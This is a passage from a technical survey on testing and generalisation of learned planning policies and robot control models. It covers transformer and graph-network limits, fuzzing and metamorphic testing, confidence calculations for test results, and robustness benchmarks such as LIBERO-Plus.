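Lights Out is the most striking comparison, because both versions are the same game on the same 5 × 5 grid. The version with conditional effects has one kind of action, "press", whose effect depends on which lights are on. The well-formed version has a separate action for every light and every combination of on and off among the lights it affects. A corner light affects three lights, so it needs 2³ = 8 actions, and the whole grid needs 512. Each action's name shows which lights it turns on and off, so a program can count the two separately.

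The way the researchers generated the data weakens this comparison. In the well-formed version, a valid plan must end with an action whose name means that all the lights it affects are on beforehand, since otherwise a light would be on afterwards. The researchers created invalid plans by replacing the last action with another applicable one, and on this grid the replacement never has such a name. A network could therefore get a perfect score by reading only the last action. In the version with conditional effects, the network stayed at chance level even on short plans. This shows that the task was hard to learn, but it can't show a failure to generalise from short plans to long ones.

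The theory is most useful for interpreting a good score. Suppose a verifier scores 99% on 200-action plans in a well-formed domain. This type of network can in principle learn a procedure that works at any length, so it's reasonable to expect a good score at 400 actions too. If the domain contains FlipFlop, the same score is more likely to depend on patterns that stop working on longer plans. The theorem doesn't show what a particular trained network has learned in either case, so a developer would still need to test it.

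### Which benchmark domains are well-formed

To see how widely their positive result applies, Sarrof and colleagues manually examined the ten domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition. In seven of them, the problem generator can produce only well-formed instances.

The action descriptions alone often don't show whether a domain is well-formed. In Ferry, the action that loads a car onto the boat adds the fact that the car is on board, but its preconditions don't require this fact to be false. The fact is still always false before loading, because the generator places every car at exactly one port and the actions never allow a car to be in two places. If an initial state had a car both on the boat and in port, the domain would no longer be well-formed and counting could give wrong answers.

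Satellite is not well-formed, because a spacecraft can take the same photograph twice. No action deletes the fact that a photograph exists, so a program could still handle this fact by checking whether any action has added it. A domain can therefore fail to be well-formed without being as hard as FlipFlop.

### Letting the network write intermediate steps

The theorems so far concern transformers that answer immediately, but language models often write out a chain of reasoning first. In principle, this lets a transformer carry out any computation, although it may not be able to learn the procedure from short examples.

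In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found that the idealised learner, with a fixed set of symbols, can generalise only on problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Transformers without written reasoning are already limited to this class. If the set of symbols can grow with the problem, the learner can generalise on any computation, provided the reasoning is in a suitable format.

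The format gives each memory location its own label, so the network can refer to it directly. The network also records a value only when that value changes, and includes the old value. In the general version of Colors, it would write "red: out to in" when red is first added to the bag and nothing when red is added again. It could then determine whether red is in the bag by counting the recorded changes, as in a well-formed domain.

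Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas on PARITY, logical formulas and permutations, but not on planning. Transformers trained from scratch didn't generalise to longer problems when they used ordinary reasoning steps, but labels and change records improved the results. For planning, this suggests it may be worth rewriting a domain or the plan format before building a larger network.

### States that graph networks can't tell apart

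Graph networks treat all objects alike, so they can handle new object names. Their main theoretical limit is that they sometimes compute the same output for states that need different actions.

An ordinary message-passing network can't distinguish two graphs if colour refinement, the repeated recolouring described earlier, gives them the same colours. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that two graphs get the same colours exactly when they satisfy the same sentences of C₂, a logic that can count but has only two variables. For example, C₂ can express that at least five blocks each have another block on top, but it can't express a relationship that involves three objects at once.

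The relational graph networks common in planning are weaker than this. *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn $C_2$ Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) shows this with an example that has two objects, a and b, and the goal q(a, b) and q(b, a). In one state, q(a, a) and q(b, b) are true, and reaching the goal takes two actions. In the other, q(a, b) and q(b, a) are true, so the goal has already been reached.

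In these networks, each fact sends a message to each of its objects. The message depends on the vectors of the objects in the fact and on the recipient's position in it. Both objects start with the same vector. In the first state, a receives a first-position and a second-position message from q(a, a). In the second state, it receives a first-position message from q(a, b) and a second-position message from q(b, a). Because a and b have identical vectors, a receives the same messages in both states, in this round and every later one.

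Chen checked this with 100,000 random sets of weights, and the outputs for the two states never differed by as much as 1%. He then trained the network on only these two states, with the correct answers 2 and 0. The average error never fell below 1, which is the error it would have if it answered 1 for both states.

The same problem can occur in Blocksworld. Suppose the goal is on(A, B) and on(C, D). In one state, A is on B and C is on D, with B and D on the table. In another, A is on D and C is on B. The first state satisfies the goal, while the second is six actions away from it. In the second state, the network can detect that A is on a block of the right kind and that the goal requires A to be on such a block, but not that these are different blocks.

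One remedy is to mark each goal fact as achieved or not before passing it to the network. *Return to Tradition* (2024) proves that a graph encoding with these marks can distinguish strictly more planning problems than the earlier relational network. Aichmüller and colleagues use such marks in their policies. Chen also recommends older encodings in which objects are nodes and facts are labelled edges between them, so that a goal and a true fact about the same two objects connect the same two nodes.

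These changes don't remove the limits of colour refinement. *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (2023) describes pairs of problems that get the same colours but have optimal plans of cost 2n − 1 and n². A network has to give both problems the same estimate, so it must be wrong by at least (n − 1)²/2 on one of them, and this error grows without limit as n increases. For n = 10, the costs are 19 and 100, and the error is at least 40.5.

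How often this matters depends on the domain. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024) searches the reachable states of benchmark problems for such conflicts. Colour refinement distinguished all states that were really different in 11 domains, or 61% of those tested. Marking the goals helped in every domain with conflicts. These results are encouraging, but they cover only states the researchers could enumerate, so a conflict could still appear in larger problems.

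### Logistics, long distances and more expressive networks

Some failures of graph networks have a clear logical explanation. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, found such a failure in Logistics. To know which city a package is in, a policy may have to combine the facts that the package is in a truck, the truck is at a location, and the location is in a city. Connecting these facts requires three variables, but C₂ has only two.

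The researchers therefore calculated the missing relationships separately and added them to the state as extra facts. When a program prevented the policy from returning to earlier states, the extra facts raised coverage on larger problems from 60% to 100%. Without that program, they raised it only from 0% to 14%. The extra facts removed a logical obstacle, but the policy still often returned to earlier states when nothing prevented it.

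Distance causes a different problem because information travels only one step in each layer of the network. A network with 30 layers therefore can't calculate a shortest path longer than 30 steps, but this limit may never show up in small training problems. In a variant of Spanner, where an agent collects tools along a corridor, a 30-layer network solved 73% of the larger test problems. Given extra facts about which locations lie beyond which others, a two-layer network solved every problem in a similar test set.

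A more general approach gives the network a vector for each pair or triple of objects, so it can represent relationships with more variables. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) describes a variant that uses one vector per pair and is as expressive as three-variable logic. A problem with 488 blocks would then need 238,144 vectors instead of 488.

Greater expressive power doesn't guarantee better results, either. Aichmüller and colleagues report that three-variable logic seems to be enough for most planning benchmarks, but that networks this expressive need a lot of data and are hard to train. Edge Transformers, one such design, often do worse than less expressive networks, even in domains that go beyond C₂. Aichmüller and colleagues instead use the short search described earlier, so the network doesn't have to represent long distances.

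### One domain can contain any planning problem

All these results refer to the instances of a domain, but those instances needn't have anything in common. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) shows this with a domain that has a single action, apply(a), and whose instances include every planning problem with a finite list of grounded actions.

The encoding turns the actions and facts of the original problem into objects. The predicates pre(a, p), add(a, p) and del(a, p) record that fact p is a precondition, an added fact or a deleted fact of action a. These entries never change. A fourth predicate, true(p), records which facts currently hold. The action apply(a) looks up the preconditions of a, checks that they are all true, and then makes the listed changes.

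For example, a Blocksworld problem with three blocks has 16 possible facts and 18 grounded actions, so it becomes an instance with 34 objects. Its initial state contains entries such as pre(pickup_A, clear_A) and add(pickup_A, holding_A). The solution is the original plan with "apply" in front of each action. A Logistics problem becomes an instance of the same domain in the same way.

This translation can make a problem exponentially larger because it lists every grounded action. Haslum and Corrêa argue that no PDDL domain could avoid this growth. If a domain's predicates have at most k arguments, an instance with m objects has at most about mᵏ facts, so its shortest plan has at most about 2^(mᵏ) steps. Some compact problems in other domains need plans so long that the translated instance would need exponentially many objects.

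For the universal domain, a generalised plan would have to be a planner that works for every domain. Haslum and Corrêa conclude that generalised planning is "futile" in the general case. They also cite earlier results suggesting it's possible only for domains whose problems can be solved efficiently.

The universal domain is an extreme case, but it shows why a test has to specify its instances as well as its domain. A policy trained on translated Blocksworld problems with seven blocks could solve translated problems with twenty. It would have generalised to many more objects within one domain, but there would be no reason to expect it to solve even a small translated Logistics problem. Similarly, in plan verification, counting additions and deletions works for the translated Blocksworld problems but fails for a translated FlipFlop problem, although both use the same action and the same four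 predicates.

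## Searching for problems on which a learned policy fails

In the Satellite tests described earlier, a planning program failed when every satellite started with an instrument switched on. Researchers found this weakness only because they thought of testing that situation. Fuzzing automates the search for such weaknesses by repeatedly modifying a system's input, favouring changes that seem likely to cause a failure. The method comes from software testing, where a crash usually means there is a bug in the program. A policy's failure is harder to interpret because the problem may have no solution.

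Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022) adapted fuzzing to planning in *Debugging a Policy*. They call a state a bug if another policy would do better from it, either because the tested policy fails to reach the goal although a plan exists, or because it reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary.

This definition covers the whole run from a state, because judging single actions can miss a failure. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in one step from either of two neighbouring rooms, but its policy always sends it to the other room. The goal is still one step away after each move, so no single move rules out success, but the robot goes back and forth forever.

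### Guided random walks

The search starts from an instance that the policy solves and collects other states of that instance in a pool. At first, the pool contains only the initial state. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random state from the pool and a random walk length of one to five actions.
2. At each step of the walk, it runs the policy from every possible next state, ignoring states that a quick check proves unsolvable. If the policy fails from one of them, that state becomes a candidate for the pool.
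3. It chooses among the other next states with probabilities proportional to the length of the policy's run. If the policy needs 10 actions from one state and 30 from another, the walk moves to the second with a probability of 75%.
4. The state at the end of the walk also becomes a candidate. A candidate enters the pool only if it contains a pair of facts that no state in the pool contains.

The walks use only applicable actions, so they never produce impossible states. The search ends after 200 states or five hours. A long run may include unnecessary actions, or the remaining problem may require a long plan.

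### Confirming that a better plan exists

Deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning, which is infeasible for many large problems. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the plan length doesn't help. If the policy takes 12 actions and a heuristic shows that at least 8 are necessary, the shortest plan may still have 12. Confirming a bug requires evidence that a shorter plan exists.

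Test oracles are methods that confirm some bugs but not all. When a policy fails from a state, one oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from there and then runs the policy from the resulting state. If the policy now reaches the goal, the extra actions and the policy's run together form a plan. Another oracle uses Aras, a program that shortens existing plans. In Blocksworld, confirming a failure requires no search, because every action can be undone and a plan can therefore always return to the initial state and continue from there.

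Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets, the network type that scored lowest in the earlier table of competition results. In the table below, the two failure columns give the average share of pool states from which the policy failed although a plan existed. The last column gives the share of solved states for which an oracle found a better plan. In Scanalyzer, conveyor belts move plants through a greenhouse.

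| Domain | Instances solved | Avoidable failures, unguided walks | Avoidable failures, guided walks | Cheaper plan found, guided walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 8.5% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| Satellite | 16 of 20 | 16.9% | 85.7% | 74.9% |
| Scanalyzer | 50 of 50 | 4.0% | 28.5% | 16.3% |
| Transport | 24 of 60 | 17.7% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Gripper | 35 of 35 | 0% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

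The researchers searched only the instances the policy had solved, so a coverage test would have counted them all as successes. In Scanalyzer, the policy had perfect coverage, yet even unguided walks of a few actions led to states from which it failed.

Spanner shows why confirmation matters. The average pool had 143 states, and the policy solved only three of them. The others were unsolvable, typically because the agent had walked past a spanner it needed and couldn't go back. Without confirmation, the policy would have appeared to fail on 98% of the states, although it solved every solvable one.

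The search took hours to produce useful results, because each decision by these networks took at least 0.2 seconds and a run can have hundreds of steps.

### Comparing a problem with an easier version

Software testers often don't know a program's correct output but do know how two of its outputs should be related. Metamorphic testing checks such relationships. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applies it to policies. If a policy solves a problem but fails on an easier version, that failure was avoidable.

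Suppose a truck with room for one package has to take two packages from a depot to a shop, and the only route goes through a crossroads. The policy picks up the first package, drives the two roads to the shop, drops it, drives back, and does the same with the second package, taking ten actions in total. The tester then adds a direct road from the depot to the shop. The old plan still works, because the truck can ignore the new road. If the policy now drives back and forth without delivering anything, the ten-action plan proves that the failure was avoidable.

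The same comparison can reveal wasteful plans. If the policy takes twelve actions with the new road, its plan is longer than the old one. If it takes nine, the comparison doesn't detect the waste, even though the shortest plan now has seven.

This works at any size and needs no planner. The new road only adds facts to the initial state. If state t contains every fact of state s, any action applicable in s is also applicable in t, and

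(s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a) ⊆ (t ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The larger state therefore still contains the smaller one after every action, so the old plan reaches the goal. This argument assumes that preconditions and goals never require a fact to be false, as in the STRIPS domains described here.

A problem can be easier despite having more objects. Placing 100 spare blocks on the table adds facts to a Blocksworld problem without changing the goal. A policy that solves a 20-block problem should therefore also solve the 120-block version. This tests whether irrelevant objects make the policy fail, but not whether it can build taller towers.

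Eniser and colleagues tested neural policies in three games with obstacles. In one, a car drives along a two-lane highway, and removing other cars makes the problem easier. They made only small changes to the problems, because a policy that copes with heavy traffic is unlikely to crash on an almost empty road. The tests found thousands of distinct bugs, even in well-trained policies.

The games also involve chance, so the researchers often fixed the random events to make two runs comparable. This can make a good decision look like a bug, because a cautious move that is best on average may still lead to a crash in one run. They report that most of the states they found this way were real bugs.

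Passing these tests is weak evidence that a policy is correct. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), who present *Gimitest*, an open-source tool for testing policies in common simulators, point out that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A policy that solves nothing would pass every test of this kind, because a test fails only when the policy solves the harder problem but not the easier one.

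### Newer searches and oracles

Eniser and colleagues designed the easier versions by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) describes how a program can find suitable comparisons between states in classical planning. For example, if one state has a plan of cost 5, and the optimal cost for a second state is provably at least 2 lower, then the second state has a plan of cost 3 or less. If the policy's plan for the second state costs more than 3, that state is a bug.

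Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, tried to guide the walks better by measuring whether the policy's run nearly formed a loop, took a detour or failed to make steady progress, rather than measuring its cost. At least one of the new measures beat both the cost measure and unguided walks in 8 of 12 domains for ASNets and in 4 of 6 for graph networks.

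The gains from guiding the walks were often small. For graph networks in Blocksworld, the share of states confirmed as bugs rose from 34.9% with unguided walks to 36.4% with the best measure. These figures include states from which the policy reached the goal with a suboptimal plan. Versions of the measures that used exact distances between states were generally not much better. The researchers doubt that further work on guiding the walks will help much.

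Methods for confirming bugs have improved more clearly. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy with 20 others saved during the same training. If one of them finds a better plan, the tested policy has a bug. An oracle can also combine parts of several policies' runs, so a policy that never reaches the goal may still contribute a shortcut.

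ASNets were tested on problems from the 2023 planning competition. In Blocksworld, the policy failed from 675 of the 4,658 states that all the oracles processed. Every legal Blocksworld problem has a solution, so all 675 failures were avoidable. The best earlier oracle confirmed 48% of them as avoidable, and combining it with the new method raised this to 75%. In Childsnack, the best oracle confirmed only 3.2% of 2,493 failures. The others may have been unavoidable, or the oracle may have missed the plans.

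The saved policies also helped with planning. The tested policy solved 42 of 60 Childsnack problems, while trying ten policies in turn solved 53.

Researchers now use similar tests for robots. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated household robot that took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but 113 when given an additional intermediate goal. The shorter route also completes the original task, so the longer one was wasteful. Across four planning models, an average of 31.9% of the tests exposed such a problem. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision Language Action Enabled Robots* (2026) extends metamorphic testing to robots whose models turn images and instructions directly into movements. For these robots, writing a separate correctness check for every instruction would be impractical.

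Confirming a bug does not identify the decision that caused it. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) combines the search for unsafe behaviour with fault analysis, which tries to identify the decisions responsible.

### Does guided search beat random testing?

A guided search is worthwhile only if it finds more failures than random testing with the same effort. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, tests policies in simulators by modifying their starting situations. It favours changes that lower the policy's reward or lead to unfamiliar sequences of states, using a statistical model to estimate how unfamiliar each sequence is. The original study reported that this model helped to find more failures, but it didn't compare MDPFuzz with random testing.

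In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In one task, the program stored the final state of each run instead of the initial state, so later tests could start from situations in which the policy had already failed. After they fixed the errors, a simpler version without the statistical model found more failures in three of the four original tasks.

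They then reimplemented MDPFuzz from scratch, added three tasks and gave each method 5,000 tests per task. MDPFuzz and the simpler version both beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The simpler version always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz, with 33% more in a driving simulator and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. The statistical model more than doubled the running time in every task except driving.

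The exception was Lunar Lander, where a policy has to land a spacecraft. All three methods did equally well, although the failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should have helped a guided search. The policy failed in only about 0.5% of situations, which made this the hardest task to test. Guided search may therefore offer less of an advantage when failures are rare, but one task isn't enough to establish this.

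These comparisons show that guided search is good at provoking failures, but they don't measure how many of those failures a better policy could have avoided.

### What a search can and can't establish

One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a policy solves every solvable instance of a domain. Each state in the pool can serve as the initial state of a new instance with the same objects and goal. The Scanalyzer policy is therefore not a correct generalised plan, despite solving all 50 test problems.

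The failure doesn't refute a weaker claim, such as 95% coverage on problems from a particular generator. The random walks can reach states that the generator never produces and that the policy never visits in its own runs. These states still matter if a person or an unexpected event can interfere with execution.

The share of bugs in a pool of states depends on how the program chose the states, so it isn't a failure rate. In Blocksworld, the share was 8.5% with unguided walks and 64.4% with guided ones, for the same policy and instances. To estimate a failure rate, testers need random samples from a known distribution, such as new problems of each size, and the estimate applies only to that distribution.

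For the same reason, a search that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is low. Sievers and colleagues found none among 4,674 states in Ferry and 5,809 in Miconic, which is encouraging, especially because the same method found many failures in other domains. But the states came from short walks around known instances, so the search could have missed failures further away. Ruling these out, even for a single problem size, would require exhaustive verification.

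The walks also never change the number of objects. Even a thorough search around 20-block problems provides no direct evidence about 50-block problems. Testers have to repeat the search on larger problems or use comparisons that add objects.

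## What test results show about a new deployment

A developer can use a test score to predict how a system will do in a new deployment, such as a warehouse with its own mix of orders, only if several assumptions hold. The test must contain enough problems to estimate the success rate, and those problems must resemble the warehouse's, or the developer must correct for the difference. The system must also handle any plan lengths or numbers of objects that the test didn't cover, and its actions and sensors must work as they did in the test.

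### What a run without failures shows

If a policy fails on a share f of all problems, the chance that it solves n randomly drawn problems in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, chance of solving 299 in a row, and one that fails more often has a smaller chance. In this sense, 299 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

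A single failure raises the required number of runs to 473. For lower failure rates, n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, so showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 problems takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The calculation applies only to problems drawn in the same way as the test problems. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives an example in which a robot policy called ABot-M0 was tested on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. The policy succeeded in all 500 runs of one group of tasks, which supports a failure rate below 0.6%. The same network then attempted 2,518 variants of these tasks, with changes to things like the camera position, the lighting and the placement of objects. It failed on 418 of them, or 16.6%, about 28 times the limit from the first test.

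The 500 runs repeated each of ten tasks 50 times, so for a deployment with new tasks, the relevant sample size is closer to ten. Suppose the policy either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Succeeding at all ten then rules out, with about 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 26% of tasks, because a policy that fails at 26% of tasks would still pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Planning tests have the same weakness if they use many initial states from only a few instances.

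Choosing a policy by its test result also invalidates the calculation. Suppose developers test 20 versions of a policy, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, on separate samples of 299 problems. The chance that at least one version has no failures is 64%. They would need to test the version they choose on a new sample.

### Reweighting the results for larger problems

If a deployment has larger problems than the test, the overall score is too optimistic for any policy whose coverage falls with size. A developer can correct this with the coverage at each size. If c(n) is the coverage at size n and q(n) is the share of the deployment's problems with that size, then

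expected success rate = Σₙ q(n) · c(n).

The following numbers are invented, but many of the measured curves have a similar shape.

| Blocks | Coverage | Share of test problems | Share of deployment problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| 30 | 85% | 15% | 25% |
| 40 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 30% | 5% | 20% |

The policy scores 88% on the test, but its expected success rate in the deployment is 69%. The policy is the same in both cases, and only the weights used to average its results differ.

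The corrected deployment estimate is also less precise than the test score, because it depends mostly on sizes with few test problems. If the test had 200 problems, only ten had 50 blocks, and the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the test score and 9 for the deployment estimate. Adding test problems with 40 and 50 blocks would reduce the deployment estimate's margin much more than adding problems with 10.

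Reweighting can't show the success rate at sizes that weren't tested. Suppose half of the deployment's 50-block problems instead have 60 blocks, a size missing from the test. The tested sizes then contribute 66 percentage points, and the overall success rate could be anywhere from 66% to 76%, depending on coverage at 60 blocks. If coverage keeps falling as problems get larger, the overall rate will be below 69%.

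The formula also assumes that problems of the same size are equally hard in the test and the deployment. This can be badly wrong, as it was for the Satellite program that failed when every satellite started with an instrument switched on. A developer who knows about such a difference can measure coverage separately for each kind of problem and weight the results, as with size.

### Sizes beyond the largest test

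A system can pass every test, however large the test problems are, and still fail at the next size. For example, a policy that solves every Blocksworld problem could be altered to do nothing when there are more than 500 blocks. Tests with 500 or fewer blocks cannot distinguish the altered policy from the original, because the two behave identically on them. Similarly, a neural transition model could predict every state correctly up to 500 blocks and be wrong at 501.

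A fixed list of object names or a fixed number of network layers can unintentionally have the same effect as such a policy.

To close this gap, a developer needs to know something about the system's form. The easiest case is an action model made of lifted STRIPS rules. If a learned Blocksworld model uses the same predicates and action arguments as the true one, its rule for stack(x, y) can refer only to handempty and to facts about x and y. The rule therefore works the same way in all states where those facts are the same.

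Six blocks are enough to produce every combination of these facts that can occur with any number of blocks. One of the combinations that needs the most blocks has other blocks directly above and below both x and y while the hand holds something else. It occurs when x is second from the top and y second from the bottom of a five-block tower, and the sixth block is in the hand. A program can therefore compare the learned and true models on all 72 grounded actions in each of the 7,057 six-block states, which takes about 508,000 comparisons. If the models agree in all of them, they agree for any number of blocks. The same kind of check on a grounded model would cover only the six blocks named in it.

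This argument doesn't carry over to policies in general, because the right block to move next can depend on entire towers. A structural theorem like that of Sarrof and colleagues makes success on larger problems more plausible, but doesn't prove it for a particular trained network. A proven size bound would be enough, meaning a theorem that if a policy of a certain form solves every instance up to some size, it also solves all larger ones. The developer would then have to check every instance up to that size, since a sample could miss one that the policy fails to solve.

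### When success at many sizes is good evidence

The same logical limit applies to everything people learn from observation, and most decisions don't require certainty. Suppose a developer thinks a policy is equally likely to have learned a general rule or to rely on patterns that work on 90% of larger problems. If it relied on those patterns, it would have a 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, chance of solving 50 larger problems in a row. After 50 successes, the probability that it has learned a general rule therefore rises to 99.5%.

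These successes are strong evidence against any explanation that predicts failures within the tested sizes. They are no evidence against a hidden limit just above those sizes, because a policy with such a limit would have passed too. The system's design affects how likely such a limit is. If the developer knows of no cap on output length, object names or network depth near the largest tested size, a limit just above that size would be a coincidence. For the same reason, after training on up to 14 blocks, success at every size from 15 to 150 is much better evidence for a general rule than success from 15 to 20.

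Size tests are also good at detecting memorised plans, since a table of solutions for small problems is useless on large ones. Without such a test, memorisation can go undetected. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test in the robot benchmark LIBERO uses the same tasks as training, with only tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating movements from its training data.

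One experiment resembles a small length test. A policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove when given each instruction separately. It consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both, a weakness that repeating the two shorter tasks could not have revealed.

### Changes that a size test leaves out

Even a policy that works at every size can fail when something else changes. The examples below stay close to Blocksworld.

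| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Effects of actions | The blocks are slippery, so a stacked block sometimes falls onto the table |
| Kinds of object | Some of the objects are pyramids, and nothing can rest on them |
| Sensing | The system receives camera images instead of an exact list of facts |
| Noise | The camera occasionally mistakes one block for another |
| Goals | Training goals always had one tower, and the new goals have several |
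| Mix of tasks | Most problems now involve repairing tall towers instead of building short ones |

An action model that is correct for any number of ordinary blocks can produce an impossible plan for a problem with two objects if they include a pyramid. Testing it on more ordinary blocks would not have revealed this. Formal verification has a similar limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that model checking explores every possible execution of a model, so its result depends on the model being accurate.

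The planning benchmarks described so far change the number of objects or the length of the plan but keep the effects of actions fixed. The taxi-route experiment, which falls outside standard planning, was an exception because its forced detours changed the available routes. Most of the evidence on other changes comes from robotics.

### New objects and new kinds of object

Tanneberg and Gienger (2023), in *Learning Type-Generalized Actions for Symbolic Planning*, tested longer tasks and new objects separately. Their program learned action models from eight demonstrations in a simulated kitchen, such as cutting a lettuce and toasting bread. The demonstrations provided 68 transitions, all from successful actions. The kitchen always contained 32 objects, even in the longer tasks.

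The program first learns a separate action for each kind of object. It then merges actions with matching effects, using a hierarchy of object types that the researchers supply. For example, if lettuce, bananas, tomatoes and onions can all be cut on the cutting board, the program finds the narrowest category that contains them all, which is food, and applies the merged action to any food. Merging reduced 39 actions to 13.

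During planning, a second method can extend an action to types for which there is no evidence. Tanneberg and Gienger call these actions "imagined", and the robot tries them to find out whether they work. The table shows how many of the four tasks in each group the robot completed.

| Tasks | Separate actions | Merged actions | Merged and imagined actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated tasks | 4 | 4 | 4 |
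| New combinations, familiar objects | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Longer combinations, familiar objects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| New combinations, new objects from familiar classes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| New combinations, new objects from any class | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Longer combinations, new objects from any class | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Using the merged actions, the model solved all the longer tasks with familiar objects. These tasks needed plans of up to 30 actions, although no demonstration had more than 15. The model would therefore have scored perfectly on a test that varied only plan length, but it solved none of the tasks that needed objects from outside the demonstrated classes, even when the plan had only five actions.

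Merging can also make a rule too general. The learned rule that food can be cut on the cutting board includes coconuts, which the researchers made impossible to cut that way. The robot tried, detected that nothing had changed, and made a new plan with a machete. It also found replacements for broken tools. Replanning is useful when a failed attempt does no harm. Where a wrong action could cause damage, testers should count first attempts separately, because success on a second attempt means the first plan contained an error.

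In *From Reals to Logic and Back*, Shah, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) also learned the predicates. Their program takes unlabeled recordings of how a robot and the objects around it move. It finds relative positions that occur unusually often, such as a gripper closed around a can, and turns each into a predicate. It then groups the changes in these predicates into actions.

| Task | Demonstrations | Objects in training | Objects in tests | Success rate | Average plan length |
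|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering items in a café | 500 | 1 | 3–8 | 100% | 74 |
| Building structures from planks | 50 | 1–2 | 3–24 | 100% | 50 |
| Packing cans into a box | 50 | 1 | 2–4 | 96% | 20 |

This is strong evidence that relations learned from one or two objects can work for many more. In the plank task, the robot also changed, from a gripper that moved freely through space in training to a seven-joint arm in the tests. But success depended heavily on the amount of training data. With a fifth of the demonstrations, the success rate was zero in the café and plank tasks and 10% in packing. With two fifths, it was at least 92% in all three. If the demonstrations never show an important relation, every task that needs it may fail.

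Some conditions stayed the same, though. The test objects were of the same types as in training, the two robots had similar grippers, and the program always knew the exact positions of all objects. When planning failed, the program could add missing relations and then relearn its actions, so the success rates may not describe a fixed model.

The table-setting model of Ajith and Chamzas shows that a model can succeed on long plans without being able to handle new objects. In the version with real photographs, it solved every problem at every plan length they tested. But its rules are grounded, meaning they are tied to specific objects, so it can't handle a new set of objects without more data. The simulated version has five objects, seven placements and 70 actions, which matches one pick and one place action for each object at each placement. By the same count, a sixth object would need 14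 more actions that the model has never observed.

This model tolerated small changes in sensing. In the robot-arm simulation, the researchers shifted the camera by up to 15 mm, added errors to the assumed object positions and varied the friction of the gripper's fingers. The part that recognises facts in images was still 99.7% accurate for familiar arrangements, compared with 100% without these disturbances.

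### Robot policies in altered scenes

Vision-language-action models are neural policies that control a robot's movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. The best ones have almost perfect scores on LIBERO, the standard test. It barely distinguishes the six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which all scored between 96.5% and 98.1%.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models with seven kinds of change: the arrangement of objects, the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, and noise in the images. Changing the starting pose lowered the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, from 97.1% to 37.2%, and that of another, π₀, from 94.2% to 6.6%. New backgrounds lowered the rates much less, to 92.4% and 78.5%.

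A high score under one of these changes can be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 81.5% of runs with reworded instructions because it largely ignored them. When the researchers removed the instructions altogether, the success rate on tasks with grocery items hardly changed. When they asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

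Zhou and colleagues observed similar behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. A policy reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, and it performed the usual task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. Two of the three models tested failed completely once the target object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position.

Zhou and colleagues' exact percentages should be read with some caution because *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) includes a corrected evaluation on this benchmark. Zhou and colleagues also count a run as successful if the goal is true at any moment, while the later paper requires it to be true at the end. The later paper did find the same pattern of failures in a second family of models.

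Fei and colleagues turned their changes into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks, which other researchers now use. The table compares three models that had no training on these altered scenes. The figures for two of them come from *NF-VLA* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026). The total also includes changes in wording and object arrangement.

| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Total |
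|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| NF-VLA | 57.0% | 53.8% | 96.9% | 87.4% | 75.8% | 72.6% |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 55.6% | 82.6% | 69.2% |

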